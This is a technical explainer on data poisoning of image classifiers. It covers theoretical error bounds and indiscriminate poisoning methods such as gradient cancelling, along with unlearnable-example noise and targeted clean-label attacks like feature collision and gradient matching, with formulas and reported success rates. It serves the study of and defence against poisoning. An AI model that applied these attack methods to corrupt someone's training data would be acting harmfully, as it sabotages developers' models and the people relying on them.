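The attacks described so far use one corrupted training set against all test images, but a targeted attacker can choose every corrupted example to cause an error on a single image. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) formalizes this attack in the PAC model. The attacker sees the clean training set, the test image and its true label, and replaces up to a set number of training examples. The attack succeeds if the classifier the developer then trains mislabels that image. Error is defined as the share of test images on which such an attack would succeed, with a separate poisoned training set for each image.

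Gao and colleagues found that learning remains possible if the attacker's share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. In one of their proofs, the attacker can alter $b$ of the $m$ training examples, and the learner trains on a random selection of only $\sqrt{m/b}$. With a million images and 100 altered ones, the learner uses 100 images, and the chance that any of them is altered is at most 1%. If the attacker instead controls 1% of the data, the learner uses only 10 images and the chance is up to 10%, however large the training set is. Gao and colleagues also proved that for some sets of candidate classifiers, no learning method works if the attacker's share stays constant.

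The harm a constant corrupted share can do depends on the richness of the class of rules, which theorists measure by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size $d$ of the largest set of images that the rules can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. For example, the rules that call an image "day" if its average brightness exceeds some threshold have $d = 1$. They can give a single image either label, but they can never call the darker of two images "day" and the brighter one "night". Rules that compare a weighted sum of 784 pixels with a threshold have $d = 785$. In such a set of $d$ images, a learner can't infer the labels of some from the labels of the others, so it has to learn each one separately from the training set.

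*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the class contains a perfect rule, the best possible error against a targeted attacker is of order $d\eta$. The lower bound uses rare pictures. Suppose $d = 10$, the training set has 10,000 examples and the attacker may alter 100 of them. Nine pictures each make up 0.5% of all images, and a tenth makes up the rest. Each rare picture appears about 50 times in the training set, so an attacker who targets one can relabel every copy. The common picture has about 9,550 copies, far more than the attacker can alter. A classifier that fits its training labels therefore fails on whichever rare picture is targeted, and rare pictures are 4.5% of the test images, an error rate many developers could tolerate.

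Now let $d = 1{,}000$, with a thousand pictures that each make up 0.1% of all images and appear about ten times in the training data. The same 100 alterations are enough to relabel every copy of any one picture, so every test image can be attacked. Distrusting the labels does not help much, because the attacker can label all copies of the target either "cat" or "dog", and nothing else in the data indicates the correct label. No method can therefore guarantee an error rate below 50%, the rate achieved by flipping a coin.

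An attacker can alter every copy of a picture only if that picture makes up at most about $\eta$ of the data, and $d$ such pictures make up about $d\eta$ of all images. To put an upper limit on the harm, Hanneke and colleagues split the training set into parts, train one classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. With 10,000 images and $\eta = 1\%$, there are 700 parts of about 14 images each. The attacker's 100 alterations affect at most 100 parts, so they can change the vote only if many of the other classifiers are also wrong. Certified defences, which come with a proof that a stated number of altered images cannot change a prediction, often use the same kind of voting.

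The order $d\eta$ gives the scale of the error, not a specific error rate. The proven upper limit is $42d\eta$, and the proven lower limit is the smaller of $d\eta/32$ and 1%. For $d = 10$ and $\eta = 1\%$, the lower limit is 0.3% and the upper limit is 420%, which guarantees nothing. This is because the parts are small, and 14 images are too few to reliably learn a rule from a class with $d = 10$. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the upper limit falls to 4.2%.

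### The poisoned coin

Often no perfect rule exists, because some photographs are ambiguous, experts disagree, or the class of rules is too simple for the task. Theorists then measure excess error, the error beyond that of the best rule in the class. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the lowest achievable excess error against a targeted attacker is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that only randomised training methods can achieve it.

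The argument starts with one ambiguous picture that people call "cat" with probability $p$ and "dog" otherwise. The developer sees 10,000 such labels and must predict the next one. The attacker knows the next label and may alter 100 of the 10,000. Without an attack, the best strategy is to predict the majority label.

Suppose $p$ is exactly one half. Even without poisoning, every method then has an expected error rate of at least 50%. The number of "cat" labels has a standard deviation of 50, so it will usually be within about 100 of 5,000. If the next label is "cat", the attacker changes up to 100 "cat" labels to "dog", which almost always makes "dog" the majority. If the next label is "dog", the attacker does the reverse. As a result, the majority vote is wrong about 98% of the time. Any other deterministic method also has some value of $p$ at which its prediction switches, and an attacker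 who chooses $p$ can choose that value. As the number of labels grows, chance variation shrinks relative to it, so even a tiny poison rate is enough to bring the error close to 100%.

The developer can limit the harm by using a random sample of the labels. Suppose the developer draws about 100 of the 10,000 labels and takes their majority. On average, only one of the 100 is altered. One label decides a vote of 100 only when the result is as close as possible, which happens about 8% of the time, so the error rises from 50% to about 58%, instead of 98%.

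No method can do much better. At $\eta = 1\%$, let $p$ rise from 40% to 60% in ten steps of two percentage points. A method that predicts well on clean data must predict "dog" nearly always at the lower end and "cat" nearly always at the upper end, so its probability of predicting "cat" must rise by about a tenth in at least one step. The attacker sets $p$ in the middle of that step. Altering 1% of the labels can then make the data look like either end of the step, and the attacker chooses the end that makes the wrong prediction more likely. The gain is of order $\sqrt{\eta}$ because the range is about $\sqrt{\eta}$ wide and each step is about $\eta$ wide, which gives about $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ steps.

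For a class with VC dimension $d$, Chornomaz and colleagues use $d$ coins, each accounting for about $1/d$ of the training set. An attacker who corrupts only the labels of the target's coin controls a share $d\eta$ of them, so $\sqrt{\eta}$ becomes $\sqrt{d\eta}$. The attacker must draw the $d$ probabilities independently, since otherwise the other coins could reveal the target's probability.

To achieve this rate for other classes, the training method picks a rule at random with probability proportional to $e^{-t\hat L}$, where $\hat L$ is the rule's training error and $t$ sets how strongly the method favors rules with low error. Altering a share $\eta$ of the data changes any rule's training error by at most $\eta$, so it changes the probability of picking that rule by a factor of at most $e^{2t\eta}$. For 1,000 rules and $\eta = 1\%$, the recommended $t$ is about 26, and the factor is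 about 1.7. Chornomaz and colleagues also show that a version of the method keeps its guarantee even if the attacker knows the random numbers before altering the data. The distribution was fixed before anyone drew those numbers, so nobody could have placed $p$ at the tipping point.

The table gives both scales without their constants.

| VC dimension $d$ | Poison rate $\eta$ | Perfect rule exists: $d\eta$ | No perfect rule: $\sqrt{d\eta}$ |
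|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 100% | over 100% |

With the constants included, the proven upper limit on excess error for $d = 10$ and $\eta = 1\%$ is well over 100%, while the proven lower limit is just under 1%. Collecting more images does not remove the problem if the attacker keeps the same share, because for every training method there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ at arbitrarily large training set sizes.

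### Worst cases and deep networks

All these lower bounds concern the worst distribution for the developer. The hard cases consist of a few pictures repeated many times, which is very unlike a real photograph collection. The closest equivalent in a real collection is probably a rare subtype, such as an unusual breed of dog, that appears in only a handful of training images. For such a subtype, poisoned images can outweigh all the clean ones even if they make up only a small share of the training set.

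Learning can still be vulnerable when the distribution is smoother. Gao and colleagues studied linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre of a sphere, with the examples spread evenly over its surface. In $k$ dimensions, a targeted attacker can prevent reliable learning from $m$ examples by altering $cm/\sqrt{k}$ of them, where $c$ is a constant below 1. With 784 pixels as the dimensions, that is less than 1/28 of the examples. In many dimensions, most of the sphere's surface lies close to any such boundary, so a slight tilt changes the label of many points.

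The limits on error also don't account for computing time. Blanc and colleagues studied methods that must run reasonably fast. If a fast method works for every distribution under malicious noise, they can convert it into one for nasty noise whose error is larger by roughly $\eta$. A method that only has to work for one known distribution may not be convertible this way. In that setting, under a standard assumption from cryptography, fast methods can learn some classes at one rate of malicious noise but not at a hundredth of that rate of nasty noise.

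The bounds on targeted attacks are almost uninformative for deep networks, and the VC dimension $d$ already makes them useless for much simpler classifiers. For a linear rule that separates two digits in Khan and Abusaqer's format, $d\eta$ reaches 100% at about 10 altered images out of 8,000, and with the constant of 42, a single altered image pushes the bound past 100%. Standard deep networks can fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 even when all the labels are random, which suggests a VC dimension of at least that order. With $d = 50{,}000$, one altered image in 50,000 brings $d\eta$ to 100%.

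The theorem does not rule out that one image is enough to attack a real network, but the actual number has to come from experiments. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that methods with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that it is easier to make a model misclassify one particular image when the model fits its training data more closely.

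## Lowering accuracy on all test images

The theoretical limits are almost uninformative for deep networks, so researchers measure the harm directly. They build the strongest attack they can, train a classifier on the result and test it on clean images. For indiscriminate poisoning, they usually treat the attacker's task as an optimisation problem with two levels. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, use this form, here with $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters:

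$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_v, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, \theta).$$

$D_{tr}$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned images that the attacker adds, and $L(D, \theta)$ is the loss of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ on the images in $D$. On the right-hand side, the developer trains the classifier as usual on both sets, without knowing which images are poisoned, and gets the parameters $\theta^*$. On the left-hand side, the attacker chooses $D_p$ so that this trained classifier does as badly as possible on the validation set $D_v$. The attacker uses these clean labelled images in place of the test set, which outsiders can rarely see.

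The budget is $\varepsilon = |D_p| / |D_{tr}|$. The poisoned images are added to the clean ones, so they make up 2.9% of the combined set at a budget of 3%, and half of it at a budget of 100%.

### Why the problem is hard

To improve a poisoned image $x_p$, the attacker needs to know how the validation loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The pixels don't appear in the validation loss at all. They affect it only through training, so the chain rule gives

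$$\frac{\partial L(D_v, \theta^*)}{\partial x_p} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L(D_v, \theta^*)}{\partial \theta^*}.$$

The last factor is easy to compute for any network, but $\partial \theta^* / \partial x_p$ is difficult because it describes how the final parameters would differ if the developer retrained with a slightly different image.

For some simple classifiers, the attacker can calculate how changing a training image would change the parameters without retraining the classifier. If the training loss has a single minimum, the gradient is zero at that minimum and must also be zero at the new minimum after the image changes. This condition gives a system of linear equations for the change in the parameters. But the system contains the second derivative of the loss for every pair of parameters. A small convolutional network with 450,000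 parameters has about 200 billion such pairs, so storing the derivatives at four bytes each takes about 800 gigabytes. The training loss of a deep network also has many minima, and developers stop training before reaching any of them exactly, so the condition holds only roughly.

An attacker can maximise the training loss instead of the validation loss, which avoids having to calculate how the poisoned images affect training. But adding images that are hard to fit can raise the training loss while the classifier still labels clean images correctly. When Lu and colleagues tried this attack against a convolutional network on MNIST, its accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%.

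### One image against a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, solved the problem for a classifier that makes the difficult factor cheap to compute. A support vector machine for two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, gives an image $x$ the score

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b,$$

and the sign of the score decides the class. $K$ measures the similarity of two images. In the linear version, it multiplies matching pixels and adds up the products. Each training image $x_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and a cap $C$. Images well on the correct side of the boundary get weight 0 and have no influence. Images too close to the boundary or on the wrong side get the full weight $C$. In between are the images exactly on the margin, whose scores are exactly $+1$ or $-1$.

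The attacker adds one image $x_c$ with a fixed label $y_c$ and wants to raise the validation loss

$$L(x_c) = \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k f(x_k)\bigr).$$

Suppose the attacker shifts $x_c$ slightly in a direction $u$. The score of a validation image then changes because its similarity to $x_c$ changes, and also because training adjusts the weights and the constant $b$. Two conditions determine this adjustment. The images on the margin must keep their scores of $+1$ or $-1$, and the sum of all $\alpha_j y_j$ must stay at zero. Differentiating both conditions gives

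$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b / \partial u \\ \partial \alpha_s / \partial u \end{bmatrix} = -\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc} / \partial u \end{bmatrix},$$

where $s$ stands for the images on the margin and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$. There is one equation for each image on the margin and one more for the sum, so a small training set gives a system that a computer solves almost instantly. Putting the solution back into the validation loss gives its gradient.

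The attack copies an image from one class and gives the copy the label of the other, for example a 7 with the label "1". It then trains the classifier, computes the gradient of the validation loss, moves the copy a small step in the direction that raises that loss, and repeats until the loss barely rises. The steps must be small because the equations hold only while no image joins or leaves the margin.

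Biggio and colleagues tested a linear support vector machine on three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. In the runs they show, a single optimised training image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the same image did when only its label was false. Optimisation also made the image look more like the digit in its false label. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, and the bottom of the 9 became rounder, like an 8.

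The training set had only 100 images, so one poisoned image made up about 1% of it. Each image has 784 pixels, and with so few images, many boundaries separate the clean ones equally well. Adding one image can be enough to make training choose a bad boundary. In theory, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can add at most one or two percentage points of error, but that limit applies when there is plenty of data and the developer picks the rule with the fewest mistakes. A support vector machine instead minimizes a sum of penalties that grow with an image's distance on the wrong side of the boundary, so an extreme image affects the result more than it would if it counted as a single mistake.

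Results also varied widely between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small samples. Their attacker knows the training data and chooses the label of the added image. They acknowledge that the attacker doesn't control the label when trusted people assign it, since someone who sees a distorted 7 may well still label it "7".

### Larger training sets and neural networks

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that doesn't require an exact minimum. It runs a limited number of ordinary training steps, 60 for logistic regression on MNIST, and treats them as one long formula. It then applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first to calculate the influence of a poisoned image. Storing the parameters after every step would take too much memory, so the method recovers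 them by running the training steps in reverse.

The attack almost doubled the error of a logistic regression classifier trained on 1,000 images of all ten digits, using less than 6% poisoned images. It could also target particular mistakes. With less than 4% poisoned images, the error on the digit 8 rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the classifier labeled 8s as 3s.

A convolutional network was much harder to poison than logistic regression. Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 pictures of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the network's error did not rise significantly. In the same setting, poisoning raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Poison designed for logistic regression had no effect on the network.

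Lu and colleagues reran both of these older attacks on the digits 1 and 7 with a constant budget of 3% and found that they weakened as the training set grew. This is probably largely because more clean images leave fewer boundaries to choose from. On the full MNIST collection, the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours (about 90 days) to lower a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

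The attack that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022 creates all the poisoned images at once. A separate network takes clean training images with their labels and returns altered images with the same labels. After each update of this network, the classifier takes 20 ordinary training steps. To estimate how the classifier will respond, the attack multiplies the matrix of second derivatives by particular vectors, which doesn't require computing the full matrix. At the end, the researchers train a new classifier from scratch on both the clean and the poisoned images.

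The attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard deep network, from 94.95% to 89.41% on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning budget of 3%. Creating the roughly 1,050 poisoned images took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. The accuracy of the convolutional network on MNIST fell by only 1.11 percentage points.

Plain label flips barely lowered accuracy. At 3%, the drop was 0.16 points for ResNet-18 and 0.01 for the MNIST network. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, two networks on MNIST lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. This result is puzzling because the only flipping rule they state for MNIST changes each label $y$ to $10 - y$. With equal numbers of true and false labels, a 3 would be labelled "3" and "7" about equally often, and nothing in the training data would favour the correct label.

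Most of these experiments measure accuracy after full retraining, but *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) measures it after a single update. A small network had already learned a toy task with points in a square, and one more training step on data with 10% poison lowered its accuracy almost to the level of random guessing. Full retraining has many more steps in which the clean data can undo the damage, so the result applies mainly to models that learn from new data after deployment.

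### Cancelling the gradient

A year later, the same three researchers found a much stronger attack, described in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). The attacker first chooses parameters that would make the classifier inaccurate. These are easy to find, because an existing method changes a trained network's parameters directly until its accuracy collapses. The attacker then looks for images that make ordinary training produce those parameters.

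Training settles where the gradient of the loss is zero. At the bad parameters $\theta_{bad}$, the clean images produce a gradient that would pull the classifier back towards good ones, so the poisoned images have to produce an equal and opposite gradient:

$$g_{clean}(\theta_{bad}) + \varepsilon\, g_{poison}(\theta_{bad}) = 0.$$

Here $g_{clean}$ and $g_{poison}$ are averages over the two sets of images. The parameters $\theta_{bad}$ stay fixed, so the attacker can adjust the poisoned pixels to bring the left-hand side close to zero without retraining the classifier. This removes the lower level of the optimisation problem.

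The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy after retraining. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 training images.

| Images | Classifier | Accuracy, no poison (%) | Label flips, 3% | 2022 attack, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 10% | Gradient cancelling, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
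| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-34 | 66.65 | not tested | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

An attacker who adds 3% poisoned data can lower an ideal learner's accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, provided that the learner has enough data and some rule classifies every image correctly. ResNet-18 lost more than four times as much. Earlier attacks had therefore made deep networks look safer than they are.

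The MNIST figures overstate what an attacker could do with real image files because the attack could use pixel values outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the drop in accuracy at a 3% poisoning budget shrank from 22.97 to 11.28 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network. The attacker must also know the clean training data and the design of the classifier.

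### A threshold for reaching given parameters

Some bad parameters are out of reach unless the budget is large enough, whatever the poisoned images look like. Logistic regression with two classes shows why. Let $t$ be the score that the bad parameters give a poisoned image, counted as positive if it agrees with the image's label. In training, that image pushes the parameters further in their current direction with a strength of

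$$\frac{t}{1 + e^t}.$$

An image that the bad parameters label with great confidence has almost no loss to reduce, so it pushes only weakly. An image near the boundary also pushes weakly, because its $t$ is small. The strength peaks at about 0.28, when $t$ is about 1.28. If the clean images push back with an average strength $P$, the two sides can balance only if $0.28\,\varepsilon \ge P$, so the threshold is $\tau = P/0.28$. For $P = 0.14$, the attacker needs at least half as many poisoned images as clean ones. Regression with a squared loss has no such peak, so any budget above zero is enough in principle.

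For deep networks, a similar calculation on the last layer gives a budget below which the attack must fail, but a larger budget does not guarantee success. Lu and colleagues report thresholds from the two-class formula because these matched their experiments better. The threshold they can prove for ten classes is about a quarter as high.

The bad parameters chosen for ResNet-18 would have lowered its accuracy by 21.69 points, and the two-class formula gave a threshold of 129%, which means more poisoned images than clean ones. With that budget, the attack lowered accuracy by 19.98 points, but a budget of 3% already lowered it by 13.73. A developer can't treat the threshold as a safe level of poison, because it applies to one set of parameters and training may settle on others that do nearly as much harm.

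### Faint changes to every training image

The attacker may instead be able to change every training image, but only slightly. The altered images then replace $D_{tr}$ in the two-level problem instead of being added to it. Each colour value can usually change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the labels stay correct. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples, but *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists several other names, including "availability attacks" and "delusive attacks". The terms overlap, but *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reserves "availability attack" for changes to the whole training set and uses "indiscriminate data poisoning" for attacks that may add images or change them without limit.

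The noise that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2021 lowers the training loss in advance. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses noise that raises the loss. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then added noise to each training image to make this network misclassify it. They released these adversarial examples with their original labels, trained new networks on them from scratch, and tested those networks on clean images.

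| Change to the training images | Clean accuracy of ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56 |
| Random noise of the same size | 90.52 |
| Noise of Huang and colleagues | 19.85 |
| Adversarial examples, up to 4 steps | 40.14 |
| Adversarial examples, up to 8 steps | 6.25 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so a network with 6.25% has learned patterns but associates them with the wrong labels. Suppose the noise makes the first network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. The photograph keeps the label "dog", so the new network learns to associate the cat-like pattern with that label. Given a clean photograph of a cat, it detects the same pattern and outputs "dog".

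Several measurements support this explanation. The new network labelled 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise. When Fowl and colleagues steered the images of each class towards one chosen other class, the new network confused exactly those classes. When they gave the altered images the labels that the first network assigned to them, a network trained on these apparently false labels classified 75.69% of clean images correctly.

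Huang and colleagues' noise leaves a network close to guessing instead of reliably wrong, probably because the noise only marks the class and is missing from clean images. The most widely accepted explanation, described in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025), comes from a 2022 study by Yu and colleagues. In every unlearnable data set that study examined, a weighted sum of the noise values almost always identified the class, and a network can learn such a simple rule more easily than the shape of a dog.

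The method also works on large datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, noise that steered each class towards another chosen class cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%. Noise made without a chosen class cut it only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that this second kind of noise pushes most images towards a few classes, which makes it less useful for telling the training labels apart.

Such noise does little harm unless it covers nearly every image, as Cai and colleagues' *FUSE* experiment also showed. In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that ResNet-18 still reached 86.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 80% of the training images carried Huang and colleagues' noise. Adding 3% more images, made by gradient cancelling, did more damage than faintly altering 80%, although the added images did not have to look like the originals.

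### Protecting personal photographs

Fowl and colleagues propose that social media companies add such noise to users' photographs before publishing them, and keep the originals for their own use. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect. The network's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%, while Huang and colleagues' noise lowered it to 16%. Each person is a separate class in such a system, so the noise can cover every picture in a class even though most of the collection is clean. Older photographs without the noise would probably undo much of the protection.

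The noise also has to withstand training methods invented after the photographs go online. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) points out that the owner can't improve the noise after publication, while anyone who suspects it can look for a countermeasure. One countermeasure, adversarial training, has been available from the start. It alters each training image at every step, in whichever way most increases the network's current error, so a faint pattern is no longer a reliable guide to the label. It raised the test accuracy of Fowl and colleagues' network from about 7% to 83.01%. Blurring the images raised it to only 11.94%, and mixing pairs of images to 15.86%.

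Adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy even on clean data. On ImageNet, it reduces the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 47.91%. The method proposed in the 2025 paper was meant to withstand adversarial training better, but a network trained adversarially on its images still reached 74.5% accuracy, which the paper reports as 21.5% below training on the originals. The paper describes such a model as largely unusable. But for someone who wants to keep their pictures out of a classifier, a model that gets three in four test images right has still learned a great deal.

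Most developers start from a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection of images, and this more ordinary practice also weakens the protection. It is safe only if nobody has poisoned that network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet and continued training all their layers on altered images. The table gives accuracy on clean test images in per cent. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

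| Images | Pretrained network | No noise | Noise of Huang and colleagues | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.10 | 61.82 | 14.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 88.39 | 80.90 | 22.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.73 | 55.53 | 20.77 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 90.96 | 37.55 | 14.37 |

A pretrained network already responds to shapes such as ears and wheels, so it can link the labels to those shapes without relying on the noise. As Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with untrained ones, the protection steadily returned. The noise still worked fairly well on house numbers, perhaps because features learned from ImageNet are less useful for digits. The effect of some other methods depended heavily on the network. One limited ResNet-18 to 23.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but ResNet-50 still reached 71.42%.

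BAIT, the new method in the table, trains the noise to override an image's content. Earlier methods added the noise for "dog" to photographs of dogs, whereas BAIT adds it to photographs of other classes and adjusts it until a pretrained network classifies them as dogs. It starts with classes that the network easily confuses with dogs and ends with the least similar ones. A network trained on the poisoned images has accuracy close to guessing on CIFAR-10, but it still reaches 20.77% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%.

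Noise that lowers a classifier's accuracy may not prevent images from being used to train networks for other tasks. Ye and colleagues added such noise to a collection of indoor scenes and trained networks on it for several tasks at once, including estimating depth and dividing a picture into regions. The noise barely reduced performance. It provides a shortcut to the class label, which is little help to a network that has to predict the depth of every pixel.

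## Making one chosen image misclassified

Deep networks can fit almost any training label, so an attacker who could add a test image to the training set with a false label would usually get it misclassified. Targeted clean-label poisoning achieves this without a false label. The attacker faintly changes correctly labelled training images from another class, the poison class, and succeeds if the trained network assigns the chosen test image, the target, to that class. For example, to make a luggage scanner classify one dangerous suitcase as safe, an attacker would alter training pictures of safe suitcases.

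### Copying the target's features

The last layer of a deep network does not work on pixels. It receives a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image, the image's features, and separates the classes with weighted sums of these numbers. Two images can look quite different to a person and still have almost the same features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to turn an ordinary image $b$ of the poison class into a poison image $p$:

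$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2.$$

Here $t$ is the target and $\phi(x)$ is the list of features of image $x$. The first term brings the features close to the target's, the second keeps the pixels close to $b$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The method repeatedly takes a small step towards the target's features, then moves the pixels part of the way back to $b$.

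Suppose the target is a fish and $b$ is a dog. The poison image looks like a dog, so people label it "dog", but it has the features of the fish. Training then shifts the boundary between the classes until those features fall on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too. This attack is called feature collision.

Developers who start from a pretrained network often train only its last layer and freeze the rest. The poison image then keeps the features the attacker gave it. Shafahi and colleagues froze InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, and trained its last layer on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poison image. They did this for 1,099 targets, each with a new poison image, and the attack succeeded every time. Average accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. But the setting favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training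 images, so training could always fit the poison image's label. Shafahi and colleagues do not expect 100% success in general.

Retraining all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network made a single poison image ineffective. Feature collision exploits a flaw in the early layers, which give an altered frog image the features of a plane. Because the altered image is labeled "frog", retraining changes the early layers until they give it frog features again, while the target keeps its plane features. The boundary between the classes hardly moved, whereas with frozen features it had turned by 23 degrees on average.

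Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different images of the poison class. To resist the attack, the network would have had to learn features that separate the target from all 50. About 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded. Attempts to get a plane classified as a frog succeeded 53% of the time for random targets and 70% of the time for the 50 planes that the network had classified with the least confidence.

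Feature collision also tends to fail if the attacker doesn't know the network that computes the features. A later attack, the convex polytope, uses several poison images whose features surround the target's. If the last layer puts all of them in one class, it also puts every weighted average of their features in that class. But the calculation stops improving once the target is just inside the surrounded region, and in a slightly different network the target may fall outside it. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, placed the target at the centre instead. They chose $k$ poison images $p_1, \dots, p_k$ to minimise

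$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\|\phi_i(t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_i(p_j)\right\|^2}{\|\phi_i(t)\|^2},$$

where $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$ are the features in $m$ networks that the attacker has trained as stand-ins. With 18 stand-ins, the calculation took 47 minutes, against almost 17 hours for the convex polytope.

In a test with frozen features, five poison images among 500 training images succeeded 42.5% of the time, and ten succeeded 57.75% of the time. The attacker's stand-in networks had been trained on the same images as the victim's network. When their training images did not overlap with the victim's, five poison images succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

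An attacker rarely knows exactly which photograph of an object the classifier will receive. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore averaged the features of five photographs of the same car, taken from different angles. The attack then worked on 49.56% of photographs from other angles, over 16 percentage points more than when they used a single photograph.

### Imitating the gradient of a false label

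Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, attacked networks that developers train from scratch, where no features are fixed in advance. If the training set contained the target with the false label $y'$, each training step would move the parameters against the gradient $g_t = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(t), y')$. The attacker can't insert that example but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient, $g_p = \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i + \Delta_i), y_i)$, points the same way. The changes $\Delta_i$ to the pixels minimise

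$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\| \, \|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The whole expression is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It ignores the gradients' lengths, which vary too much during training to match.

The attacker takes one network trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. The attacker adjusts the pixels of images from the poison class in 250 small steps so that the images imitate the gradient of a single mislabelled image, never changing a colour value by more than a set limit. Geiping and colleagues repeated this from eight random starting points and kept the best result. Lu and colleagues later used a related idea for indiscriminate poisoning, but their poisoned images had to cancel the gradient of the clean data.

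Geiping and colleagues proved that if the angle between the gradients stays clearly below 90 degrees and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers the loss for the false label. The attack aligns the gradients at only one set of parameters, while training passes through many. But when they measured the alignment during training, it stayed positive on average throughout in a poisoned ResNet-18 and was negative in a clean network.

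Developers usually crop, shift and mirror training images at random, which disrupts the attacker's carefully chosen pixels. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same random changes while making the poison.

In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 1% of the training images, changing each pixel value by up to 16 on the 255-point scale. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts against a ResNet-18, compared with 3.75% for the bullseye polytope and 1.25% for feature collision. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues tested ten targets and trained one network for each. Gradient matching succeeded on eight of the ten by altering 0.05% of the training images, with changes of up to 8. Making the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor.

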